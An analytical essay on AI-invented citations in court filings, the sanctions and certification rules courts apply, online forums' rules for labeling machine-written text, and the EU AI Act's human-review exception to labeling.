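Law360 reported the two unnamed federal cases in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* and *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In the first, the magistrate judge fined the local lawyer's two colleagues $3,000. The invented cases alone do not explain the Ohio lawyer's penalty. The lawyer also owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, many of them for neglecting clients, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The *Couvrette* figure includes the other side's legal fees.

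Courts mostly reserve heavier penalties for what lawyers do after they are caught. In both *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the judges wrote that prompt candor would probably, or might, have earned a lighter sanction. The US Justice Department treats its own staff similarly. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, when his invented quotations had come from an AI platform. Department investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candor. This approach gives lawyers a good reason to confess quickly but a weaker reason to check before filing, because a lawyer who files unread citations and apologizes at once may face little or no penalty.

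Clients can suffer more than their lawyers do. In *Prososki*, a man lost the appeal of his divorce decree because of a brief his lawyer wrote.

### Declarations of AI use

Some courts also require a statement about AI use. Since December 2024, the federal court in Nebraska has required a certificate with every brief. According to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such orders, the certificate must say either that no generative AI was used in drafting or that a human signatory verified the accuracy of all generated text. Other judges impose the requirement case by case. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered the firm in *Lnu* to certify its filings for two years. In *An v. Archblock* in 2025, Will denied a self-represented man's motion because of its false citations and issued the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of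 Generative AI*.

Skeptics say these declarations add nothing to the duty to check. Rule 11 already makes the signer vouch for every legal argument, and a lawyer who signs a brief without reading the cases can sign a second form just as easily. If her account is accurate, the lawyer in *State v. Smith* could truthfully have certified that no AI was used, and the brief would still have cited two nonexistent cases.

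A declaration can shift attention from the content to the paperwork. Judge Gerrard, a federal judge in Nebraska, found no substantive misrepresentation of law in a brief that a plaintiff had filed without the certificate, but warned that more AI use without the certificate could bring sanctions. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that decided *Fletcher*, considered requiring a certificate with every filing but declined to do so.

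The Florida Supreme Court adopted a better compromise in May 2026. Its amended rules require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). This is a declaration about checking, and it covers misremembered cases as well as invented ones. It might also remind a hurried lawyer to check just before filing, though there is no good evidence yet on whether it does.

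Most recently, in October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, recommended that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool generated or influenced the substance of their statements. An earlier case shows why someone might want this. A police officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with a crime victim's mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for the most "tear-jerking" statement possible, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian. The Court of Appeal judges said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way.

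Witness statements are an exception to the claim that the tool is irrelevant. A lawyer's argument is good if the law supports it, whoever drafted it, but a witness statement is evidence of what one person remembers, in that person's words. If a model supplied the words, the witness could read every line, agree with it and sign to vouch for its accuracy, but the court would still lose some of what it wanted to know because the words would not be the witness's own.

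### How many cases there are

Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches data analysis to law students, started his database in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. An entry may record only a warning. The database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

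Matthew Lee, a barrister, records confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors across the United Kingdom, together with related false citations. His tracker had 76 entries on 3 September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 on 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Its figure is lower because it covers one year and a smaller area, and the two collections use different criteria.

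Entry 101 in Lee's tracker concerns a senior lawyer for the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crimes for the state in England and Wales. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that she had cited a non-existent precedent to the High Court. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer in an internet search (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*). If so, she may never have decided to use a chatbot, and in that case a duty to check whatever one finds is more useful than a rule about choosing to use AI.

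### Whether the penalties deter

After *Mata*, the programmer Willison (2025) suspected that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, Charlotin had counted 116 cases. By Vaquill's count, decisions involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October.

That looks bad for the view, but a higher count could also come from more lawyers using AI or from courts and researchers getting better at finding errors. Greater use cannot easily explain the whole rise. US lawyer cases multiplied by almost 15 from 2024 to 2025, so lawyers would have had to file about 15 times as many AI-assisted papers for use alone to explain it, and many were already using these tools in 2024. Better detection probably explains a good part of the rise. Opponents learned to look up unfamiliar cases, judges began to write about the problem,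 and Charlotin built a collection that relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings courts receive, so nobody can calculate the failure rate.

The number of cases began to fall in 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. At that pace the fourth quarter would end near 200. Cases discovered late will make the fall somewhat smaller. If the quarters go by the date of the decision, the database had 2,184 cases in total on 10 October and 2,217 from before October in late November, so it gained at least 33 older cases in about six weeks. Additions at that rate are too small to explain the whole drop.

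Supporters of the signature rule would like to credit the penalties. The timing fits, since the court in *Couvrette* issued its first order in December 2025 and its second in March 2026. In April, heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026) described penalties as becoming harsher. Charlotin, however, mostly credits better AI models and tools, and he does not regard invented citations as a major problem.

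Only lawyers face professional discipline, so a rough test of whether it is driving the fall in cases is whether their share of the database is shrinking. Subtracting the 2026 quarters from the November total leaves 944 cases from earlier years, and US lawyers account for 225 of them, or 24%. They account for 361, or 29%, of the roughly 1,240 cases from 2026 that the database held in October. Better coverage of American courts could explain the increase, and lawyers may have taken up AI later than others, but the figures don't support the idea that discipline reduced the number of cases.

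Lawyers have little financial reason to check. At five minutes a citation, checking a brief with 30 citations takes two and a half hours, which costs $1,000 for a lawyer whose time is worth $400 an hour. A payment appears in 27% of the US lawyer cases, and the median payment is $3,000, so the typical cost of getting caught is about $800, even before allowing for the chance of escaping notice. This is only a rough guide, because the median leaves out the effect of a few very large awards. Most of the incentive to check has to come from fear for a license, a client or a reputation.

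Even that fear does not deter some lawyers. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, decided in December 2025, a federal judge in Mississippi removed the lawyers from the case and ordered an audit of all their past filings. The court identified five other cases in which the same firm or attorney had admitted misusing AI, although the attorneys had attended professional training, according to Charlotin.

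The falling count also depends on which errors it includes. Invented citations are the most common, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), but misrepresented precedents and false quotations are also common. Better models should remove the invented cases first, while a brief like the corrected one in *Leiske* will enter the database only if somebody reads the decisions it cites.

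### People without lawyers

Most of the people in these databases are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 US cases in October, 885 involved someone representing themselves. In Lee's UK collection the share was 64%, counting unrepresented companies and lawyers acting for themselves, compared with 18% for lawyers acting for clients. Neither figure shows which group is more careless, because nobody knows how many filings each makes.

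Lawyers' professional duties do not bind people who represent themselves. They have no license to lose, and neither Opinion 512 nor *Ayinde* was written for them. Rule 11 does apply, since they must sign their filings and certify the same four things. But the inquiry it requires need only be reasonable "under the circumstances," which allows for a person who has never read a court decision. In one American case, a plaintiff admitted knowing little about legal research and said he had believed his sources were accurate. The magistrate judge imposed no penalty, but she ordered him to attach a sworn declaration to any later filing he prepared with AI, naming the tool, marking the passages it wrote and confirming that they were accurate, as Ropes & Gray describes.

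A declaration may still help someone without a lawyer. A person suing a former employer may learn from the form that citations need checking, which a lawyer already knows. The Civil Justice Council's working group said that people without lawyers urgently need guidance on using AI.

Anyone can look up a case before citing it. Free services such as Google Scholar and the British site BAILII publish large numbers of judgments, and a litigant who cannot find a case there should not cite it. Judging whether a real case supports an argument takes training, which people without lawyers lack. A strict signature rule would bar them from using the best drafting help they can afford, while a lenient one would shift the checking to the court and the other side.

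That work is growing. Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, told the Guardian that a court may now receive 60 rambling pages from a commercial AI where a lawyer would have written three. Zeta's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* reports a warning from Judge Linda Kevins in New York that invented citations waste the opposing party's and the court's time and money, and may harm the reputation of judges named on the bogus opinions. Her warning applies no matter who signed the filing. A lawyer with a firm and an insurer can pay a fine that compensates the opponent for some of the lost time, but a person who could not afford a lawyer seldom can.

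## The view that machine-written text must be marked as such

Some people want authors to label machine-written text even when it is accurate, because readers otherwise assume that a person thought the words and meant them. A witness statement loses part of its value when a model supplies the words, even if the witness agrees with every line, and they think the same is true of much ordinary writing. Users and moderators of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, have argued for this view at length and rewritten the site's rules accordingly.

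### The argument from testimony

The argument comes from *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay about large language models (LLMs) by the LessWrong user TsviBT (2025). TsviBT argues that readers decide how far to believe a text, what to ask its author and whether to trust that author next time, and that these decisions depend on how the text came about. TsviBT offers this as a reply to the essay's opening objection, that if two people think differently but publish identical texts, the difference in their thinking can't matter to a reader who has only the text.

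Someone who asserts a claim also implies that they believe it for good reason, that it matters to the conversation and that they will explain it if asked. They stake some reputation on it, and over the years readers learn whose word to trust on which subjects. Readers can also ask an author for examples, for rejected alternatives and for the points the author is least sure of, but an author who posted a chatbot's answer has nothing to base a reply on.

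One of TsviBT's examples shows why the origin of a claim matters. David decides that Alice should be shunned because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David is relying on one source but thinks he has two. Machine text makes that mistake easy to repeat. A manager who reads the same claim in three reports cannot tell whether three analysts found it independently or all asked the same chatbot.

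The argument applies even if every figure in the analyst's report is correct. A manager who asks why the report ranks one competitor above another will still find that the analyst never ranked them.

TsviBT also argues that there is never a good occasion to post such text. If it contains something surprising that the author has not investigated, the author does not know it well enough to post it. If the author has investigated, they can write something better unaided. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to post it. The second claim is the weak one, because many people understand a subject but write badly, especially in a second language. TsviBT would still prefer their clumsy version, because a reader can often work out what a struggling writer meant.

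TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens the more a person changes a machine draft. It also applies more strongly to some kinds of text than to others. To illustrate this, one commenter imagined two posts. One consists of a 2,000-digit number that refutes a famous conjecture in arithmetic, and anyone can confirm the refutation by computer. The other collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses from interviews with Vietnam veterans. If a model generated both, the number would be as valuable as before, but the accounts would be worthless. Most reports contain both kinds of material. For example, a reader can look up a cited figure but has to take the author's word for what customers seemed to want.

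### Dropping the claim about minds

TsviBT's case includes the premise that, as of 2025, no mind of the relevant kind was behind a model's text. Commenters disputed this, and one pointed out that a model given a hard scientific task writes code, corrects itself and looks things up, which is a kind of investigation. TsviBT replied that models probably have the internal states needed for grammar or for knowing the capital of Iraq, but lack the deeper processes that produce new concepts. Supporters of a rule based on this premise would have to defend the premise again for every new generation of models.

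LessWrong's moderators avoid the dispute with an argument that depends only on the fact that someone else produced the text. Their 2026 announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, credits the essay and compares unlabeled machine text to plagiarism. People usually condemn plagiarism for stealing credit, but it also misinforms readers about what the author believes. An author asked to defend a confident sentence may have to admit that they did not write it and, on rereading, are not that confident.

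This version is easier to defend, but it covers human ghostwriters too. One commenter on TsviBT's essay accepted that and said that ghostwriting had never become a problem only because ghostwriters cost so much more than a chatbot. Dawn Drescher, however, argued that AI ghostwriting deserves no special attention, because senior researchers often talk an idea through with a junior colleague who then writes the article. She was commenting on the *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026), the rules of a discussion site for effective altruists.

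Readers' expectations explain much of this disagreement. Nobody expects a chief executive to have drafted the annual report, so staff who write it mislead no one, whereas readers of a forum post expect "I was surprised by this" to report an actual surprise. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) follows a personal rule along these lines. He himself writes any text on his blog that expresses opinions or uses "I". He lets a model draft documentation for his software, but he removes sentences such as "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain", because the model has made up the reason.

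### One minute per 50 words

LessWrong's first policy, a year before the labeling rule, was concerned more with the work behind a text than with its wording. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) let people post AI-assisted text if they had added significant value to it and would vouch for everything in it. They could not include information they had not verified or did not understand. As a rough guide, the moderators asked for at least one minute of work per 50 words. They also told writers to avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. Anyone who did not want to do the work could put raw output in a labeled, collapsed section if the post made sense without it. *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* had earlier proposed much the same choice between labeling AI output and improving it.

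For the analyst's 10,000-word report, one minute per 50 words comes to 200 minutes. That is 20 times the ten minutes the analyst spent, and a sixth of the 20 hours it would have taken to write the report by hand. A careful reader covers 50 words in 12 seconds, so a minute is enough to read them five times, or to read them once and do a fair amount of editing.

Checking the footnotes is not enough. Reading the report once takes 40 of the 200 minutes, which leaves time to check 32 of the 60 footnotes at five minutes each. Reading the report once and checking every footnote would take the analyst about five hours and 40 minutes. For a heavily referenced document, the duty to verify everything required more time than the minute count did.

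Moderators could see a text's style but not how long its author had spent on it or whether the author had checked it. In the comments, one moderator wrote that output from a vague prompt would almost certainly fail, since models write in the typical AI style by default. A user replied that people could tell the model to avoid that style. An author who spent 200 minutes on a draft but kept some of its phrasing could therefore break the rules, while one who spent two minutes and asked for a different style might get through.

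By 2026 the moderators considered the style requirement a "de-facto ban on LLM use", which they had not intended. They had enforced it mostly consistently against new users but very inconsistently against established ones. They blamed their moderation setup, in which an administrator reviews a new user's first posts but most established users' posts go live without review.

### LessWrong's labeled blocks

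In March 2026 the moderators began judging text by its origin instead of the effort put into it. Authors must put "LLM output", which is broadly defined, inside a marked block that names the model.

| Needs a labeled block | Needs no label |
|---|---|
| Text that a model wrote entirely | Human text that a model lightly edited |
| Human text that a model substantially edited | Human text containing facts, arguments or examples found with a model's help |
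| Model text that a human then edited | Computer code |

The moderators enforce this with a detector that automatically rejects posts scoring above a threshold for unlabeled machine text. Established users' posts now go through it too, and the moderators announced that they would lower the threshold. They later added a note to *New LessWrong Editor!* that first-time users face something closer to a ban on any AI text. People who are not fluent in English may write in their own language and have a model translate word for word, without improving anything.

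The new rule is better suited to enforcement by detector than the old one, because it concerns wording, and a detector estimates whether a model produced the wording. But applying it still takes some judgment. The moderators' footnote on what counts as "substantially" edited is "We'll know it when we see it." In the comments they explained that a few suggested changes to separate sentences count as light editing, while rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs does not. When a user worried about picking up a useful term from a chatbot, a moderator replied that the rule concerns whole phrases and that authors should talk to models a lot while writing.

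Human editing, however thorough, no longer removes the label. The moderators' reason is that models change meaning as they edit. They swap words and add qualifiers, and authors tend not to notice because they skim prose in that style. The European Union's labeling rule, by contrast, has an exception for text that a person has reviewed.

Readers complained that they could hardly see the blocks, which the site distinguishes mainly by a different typeface and by markers at the start and end. Several thought that only the first paragraph of the sample block came from the model, and one reader follows the site through software that does not display the blocks at all. The moderators had deliberately made the design subtle. They wanted curious readers to be able to find out where a passage came from, but feared that a conspicuous box would discourage authors from using AI or push them into hiding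 it. Another moderator would have preferred something more like a quotation, so that people skimming would not mistake machine text for the author's own. Both concerns are valid, because authors resist conspicuous labels and readers can miss subtle ones.

### The Effective Altruism Forum's two attempts

The Effective Altruism Forum started with a lighter rule. In May 2026 its moderators Toby Tremlett and Francis required authors to disclose at the top of a post if a model had written large parts of it. They rejected a ban, arguing that it would hurt writers whom AI helps to express their ideas. They also rejected leaving AI use unrestricted and relying on readers' votes, which they argued would waste time on posts that look good but contain a couple of bullet points' worth of thought. Readers could decide whether to read a disclosed post, but the moderators moved low-quality posts off the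 front page.

They also meant the disclosure as a mild deterrent. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a commenter, thought that placing the notice at the top implied something shameful and that authors might work in a way that avoided it even if the post came out worse. Tremlett confirmed that he partly wanted to make AI drafting slightly less attractive, and expected few posts to suffer.

The disclosure rule lasted eight weeks. Tremlett and Francis reported that it failed in two opposite ways. Authors who had used AI only for research, or not at all, wrote unnecessary notices, while low-effort machine-written posts opened with a statement that the author had substantially edited the text and endorsed it. The moderators gave no numbers, but the pattern is unsurprising, since the statement takes a few seconds to write and the editing takes hours. Courts that require certificates of AI use face the same problem.

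Since July 2026 the forum has labeled posts itself. It runs each one through Pangram, a commercial detector, and marks it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or leaves it unmarked. Authors can see the result on a saved draft and dispute it. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text go unlabeled. They found Pangram remarkably accurate in their own use.

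Nick Laing, a forum user, gave the clearest defense of these labels. He wrote that readers can judge an argument for themselves and vote on it, but cannot tell whose words they are reading. He values the exchange between people as well as the argument, and would skip a post if a model had written half of it. He can therefore use a label to decide whether to read a post, even if it doesn't indicate whether the post is accurate.

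Others argue that authors should disclose their use of AI to be honest about their methods. Fairless (2026), in *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure*, wants organizations to adopt strong norms for disclosing AI use in their external communications. The post opens with a disclosure that its author drafted and edited it and that Claude and Grammarly did a light copyedit.

### Code and conversation

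The web-platform-tests project, which maintains a shared set of tests for web browsers, has stricter rules on marking for discussions than for code. Its *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* allows contributors to write code with a model and encourages but does not require them to mention it. When contributors describe a problem, explain a proposed change or answer a reviewer, the main text should contain no machine-written passages. Anything a model wrote must carry a label and sit in a collapsed section, or in a quotation block if it is no longer than a paragraph.

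Each proposed change must also come from one person, who writes the description, understands the whole change and is ready to discuss it. The difference in treatment is reasonable because reviewers can run code to see whether it works, but a contributor's explanation helps them only if it shows what the contributor understands.

The Rust Project's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) gives the same reason from the reviewer's side. Reviewers for Rust, a programming language, kept receiving answers that contributors had pasted from a model. "We want to hear your thoughts, not a machine's," they wrote, adding that they could have asked a model themselves. They called the practice a breach of trust, because a reviewer assumes that a real person is trying to do good work. Some contributors had listed "git diff --check" as verification, although that command looks for stray spaces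 and leftover merge markers and cannot show that a program works.

### Authors who dictate or edit heavily

The most detailed objection to LessWrong's rule came from Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models. He often dictates a full rough draft, gives Gemini the recording with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result until he is happy with it. By his reading of the rule, four of his popular posts would have needed labels. He complained that it put many kinds of help, with very different amounts of human work, into one format that suggests "this is LLM slop which you should ignore." Rather than label his posts that way, he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere.

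Readers' comments support his account of the reaction, though these are only a few remarks. One reader mostly skips labeled sections and asked for a button to collapse them. Another welcomed the labeled blocks because they would show which authors to ignore. But if readers skip labeled text, careful authors lose readers by being honest, while careless ones who evade the detector keep theirs. In *A letter to the Editor*, a newcomer named Richard accepted that moderators should remove blatant machine text but asked for "quality control, not a purity test" when a piece is informative.

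A label can also make readers doubt true testimony. A commenter on TsviBT's essay singled out first-person lines in a prominent post that its author had reworked with Claude Opus 4.1, including one about spending time online unsupervised as a teenager. The post's author then published the original draft, which contained those lines word for word. Readers could not have learned this from the finished text, whether or not it was labelled.

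Nanda suggested a scale showing how much AI had contributed, and then a simple statement that he stood by the content as much as if he had written it himself. A moderator rejected both. The moderator's site is trying to protect testimony, and the moderator thought the scale would achieve almost nothing because readers of a post marked "50% AI written" could not tell which of its first-person remarks were real. The Effective Altruism Forum disagrees and uses such a scale for its labels, which are meant to help readers choose what to read.

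The moderator objected to the statement because, he said, people are surprisingly bad at judging whether they really stand behind a model's wording. He said that well-regarded users of the site make this mistake too, though less often than newcomers, and he expected the problem to grow as models become more persuasive. The moderators have read a great many submissions, so his impression deserves some weight, but they published no count or test of it. Nanda partly agreed. He said he had never noticed a piece of AI-heavy writing done well, which puzzled him because it shouldn't be hard for a good user.

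Another author dictated a long series of posts, had Claude clean up the transcripts, and edited them himself. At first he reported that the results were no worse than his normal writing. When he reread them later, he found them "basically useless", and he eventually replaced almost every sentence. He mostly blamed his dictation, which left out steps that he understood and his readers did not. This gives the moderators some support, since he had approved text that he would not stand by later. But the fault was in his explanation, not in words that Claude had added, and people misjudge their own drafts in the same way.

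Nanda got his exemption. The moderators decided that lightly edited dictation needs no block, and noted that all four of his posts passed the detector. They also offered to look at other heavily edited posts before publication. That is a sensible way to treat a careful author, but it depends on a moderator's judgment, and a new user with the same habits is less likely to benefit from it.

### Errors that arrive in human wording

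Brad West, another Effective Altruism Forum user, asked why labeling should depend on whether a model drafted the text. He argued that someone can believe a model's mistaken research and retell it in their own words, while someone else can check every claim and let the model phrase them. Laing replied that votes will sort good research from bad, and that he wants the label so he knows who is talking to him.

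LessWrong has had a case of the first kind, a featured post on solar storms whose author had used models for research. When readers questioned it, a moderator at first defended the decision to feature it. Then a user, Jeffrey Heninger, reported an expert's opinion that "The plasma physics in this post is mostly wrong." The moderator tentatively accepted that the post contained more errors than he would have wanted, but still thought that its main thesis held. The 2026 rule does not require a label on a post that a person writes from a model's research.

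The analyst could also have satisfied the wording rule on both forums by retyping the chatbot's findings in new sentences, and footnote 14 would still have cited a survey that never took place. One LessWrong commenter said they cared far more about knowing when a model had done the research than about who chose the words, and proposed that authors flag any fact that a model produced and nobody independently verified.

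## The view that human review can replace the label

The European Union's 2024 AI Act does something close to what that commenter wanted for text on matters of public interest. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text on such matters must say so, unless a person has reviewed it and someone has accepted responsibility for publishing it.

Supporters of this exception argue that newspaper readers have rarely known which reporter, news agency or subeditor wrote a particular sentence, and rely on the paper to check it and answer for any errors. Readers therefore lose little if an editor does the same with a machine draft. And if publishers had to label everything a model had touched, the same label would appear on carefully checked articles and on ones nobody had read. Nanda made much the same complaint about LessWrong's blocks.

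### What Article 50(4) requires

The rule is in the second half of Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026. It binds "deployers", the Act's word for people and organizations that use an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. When employees use a chatbot at work, their employer is the deployer. The rule also binds deployers outside the EU if they foresee people in the EU using the text.

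The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explained the rule in guidelines it published in July 2026, the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). A text needs a label only if it meets three conditions:

- It is published, so that a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay.
- It aims to inform, by communicating knowledge, opinions or facts.
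- It concerns a matter of public interest. The Commission reads this broadly, to include politics, public services, justice, health, the environment, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people may want to debate.

An AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision meets all three conditions. So do a lifestyle website's comparison of diets for people with a particular disease, if a model altered parts of it, and a listed company's report to investors. The rule doesn't cover fantasy novels or product descriptions that make no claims about matters such as health or safety. It also doesn't cover a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user, because nobody has published it.

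Publishers have to put the label where readers will see it at the start, without clicking on anything, so a line in the terms of use is not enough. AI companies must also mark their systems' output in machine-readable form, but the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) points out that this does not relieve publishers of their own duty. Texts published before 2 August need no label, but a text that a model wrote in July needs one if a website publishes it in September.

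### What the Commission accepts as review

The exception requires both that someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it and that a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission defines human review as the deliberate examination of a text's substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgment, who must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that someone, such as an editor-in-chief, actually has the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including the accuracy of the information and the trustworthiness of the sources.

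The Commission also said that correcting spelling and grammar or having an editorial policy does not count as review. Automated review does not count either, so a publisher cannot rely only on software that looks for false references. The Commission also excluded "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement", which describes nominal review almost exactly. Paul, Weiss concluded that the exception "has a high bar".

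The guidelines include examples on both sides of the line.

| Text | Checking before publication | Can it go without a label? |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article that a model altered or summarized | Editorial control by the editor-in-chief | Yes |
| Academic blog post that a model altered | Internal peer review | Yes |
| AI-generated public safety warning | Approval by a public official | Yes |
| AI-generated sustainability report of a listed company | Review by staff in relevant functions, such as compliance | Yes |
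| AI-supported translation of a human article | Human review of the translation | Yes |
| Website's AI-generated articles on EU policy | None | No |
| AI-generated articles that another AI system reviewed and edited | Superficial grammar check by a human editor | No |
| AI-generated, self-published book on climate change | None by any competent person, or by the platform selling it | No |

The Commission also names who holds editorial responsibility in the first three examples: the newspaper's publisher, the research center that runs the blog and the public agency behind the warning.

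The failing examples are easy to judge because nobody examined the substance. The safety warning is harder. An official has reviewed it if they compared it with the forecast, but the published warning would look the same if they had only read the first line and clicked "approve". South Africa's Cabinet approved two policy papers containing invented references. Under the Commission's definition, that approval would have counted as review only if someone had also checked the substance.

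The Commission did not specify how much fact-checking is enough. Checking all sixty footnotes in the analyst's report takes five hours, while a busy reviewer might check only ten in 50 minutes, and either reviewer could say that they had checked facts. If only footnote 14 is false, a random sample of ten has a one in six chance of including it. If five footnotes are false, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 61%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether a report is badly sourced, but a poor way to find a single bad figure.

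The requirement for relevant knowledge is useful because an outsider will seldom catch a misdescribed source. LessWrong's moderators featured the post on solar storms, and it took an expert in plasma physics to object to the physics. An editor without that expertise could have examined every paragraph deliberately and still not have met the Commission's standard for review.

The exception also lapses if a model makes a substantive change after the review. For example, if an editor approves an article and a colleague then has a chatbot shorten it for the newspaper's app, the shorter version needs a new review or a label.

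Deloitte's late use of AI tools on its Australian report shows why the order of AI use and human review matters, although the EU rule did not apply to the report. Shortening the summary of a court case was clearly a substantive change. Formatting citations seems like the clerical work that the rule exempts, yet Deloitte blamed the tools for the false references. A cautious publisher would have someone recheck the references after any AI tool has been used on them.

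### Who is responsible

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including for the review. An individual, an editorial board or a company can hold it. The European Commission wants the public to be able to find out who holds it and how to contact them, for example in a website's legal notice or on a book's publication page.

This is weaker accountability than American courts impose on lawyers. A lawyer who signs a brief certifies it and can be personally penalized for errors in it, as Rollo was in Delaware. Under Article 50(4), a publishing company can hold the responsibility while the person who checked the text remains anonymous. There are fair reasons for this, since a newspaper article may pass through several hands and a company can afford to pay damages. But an employee who skips the check risks only whatever discipline the employer chooses.

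### Showing that a review took place

An authority that asks why an article has no label needs a way to find out whether anyone reviewed it. The independent experts appointed to write a code of practice for the labeling rules have changed their answer on how to do this since their first draft. That draft came out on 17 December 2025, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Cooley.

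The first draft would have required publishers who relied on the exception to keep documentation. According to *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act*, by the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists, this would have had to include at least the identity of the editor-in-chief, a description of the publisher's measures for reviewing text before publication, the date of approval, and a reference to the final version.

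The unions objected that this would turn editorial work into paperwork for the state. Editors in Sweden and Norway are already legally responsible for what they publish, and both countries' constitutions protect press freedom. The unions argued that if a newspaper had to document its editorial decisions to qualify for an exception meant for journalism, the authorities would gain indirect oversight of those decisions. They also thought the requirement would undermine journalists' exemptions under data protection law. They proposed a presumption that media outlets with legal responsibility for their content exercise editorial control.

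The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, which came out in June 2026, largely meets these objections. Its Commitment 4 lets media companies that are already subject to editorial standards rely on their existing procedures. Everyone else who signs the code must have a policy for review or editorial control before publication, with at least two elements:

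- the name, role and contact details of the person or organization with editorial responsibility
- an overview of the procedures and staff that the publisher devotes to review.

Signatories must also publish contact details for whoever is responsible. They may document the review of individual texts but do not have to.

The unions had a strong argument for newspapers, but it does not explain why the experts dropped the records for everyone else. A listed company publishing a sustainability report has no confidential sources to protect and no editorial independence from the state to defend. Recording the reviewer's name, the date and the version reviewed would take a minute or two per report. This log would not prove that the reviewer had opened the sources, but it would give an investigator a person to question, and reviewers who know their names are on file may take more care.

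The European Commission says that an editorial policy alone does not count as review, but the evidence expected from signatories to the code is mainly a policy. The Commission has also told signatories that authorities will focus on whether they have followed the code. An authority could therefore find no fault with a company whose designated reviewer reads only the first page of each document.

Signing the code is voluntary, and around 190 organizations had signed by 31 July, Paul, Weiss reported. That total includes AI companies that signed because of their own marking duties. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Organizations that don't sign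 have to show compliance by other means, such as comparing their own measures with those in the code, and can expect more requests for information.

### Fines and enforcement so far

A company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €1 billion is €30 million. For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a publisher with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000. When authorities set a fine, they consider how serious and deliberate the breach was and may treat adherence to the code as a mitigating factor.

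National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing, either on their own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may file. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that enforcement began on 2 August. Four months later, no fine or case over unlabeled text seems to have made the news. That is unsurprising for a new rule, and authorities may have opened investigations without announcing them.

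Proving a breach will often be hard because an authority has to establish both that a model wrote or altered the text and that the publisher doesn't qualify for the exception. An invented reference is good evidence that the publisher doesn't qualify but, as the KPMG case showed, weaker evidence that a model wrote or altered the text.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company could argue in court that a lighter check than the Commission describes still counts as "human review", the Act's term. The Commission approved the text on 20 July but had not yet formally adopted it. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed adoption until the translations were ready, and the guidelines were to apply only from then. They have probably been adopted since,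 because the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, offers 22 translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

### Documents outside the rule

The requirement that a text be published excludes most documents people receive at work. The European Commission excludes internal texts, such as those on a corporate network, and private correspondence, including correspondence for professional purposes. It also excludes a consultant's AI-altered advice to a client on complying with regulations.

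The analyst's report on competitors is therefore outside the rule. The analyst could email it to everyone in the company, unreviewed and unlabeled, without breaching Article 50(4), even with footnote 14 in it. Court briefs are presumably outside the rule too, since lawyers write them for a judge and an opponent and not to inform the public. So are most posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, whose authors mostly write in their spare time and are therefore not deployers.

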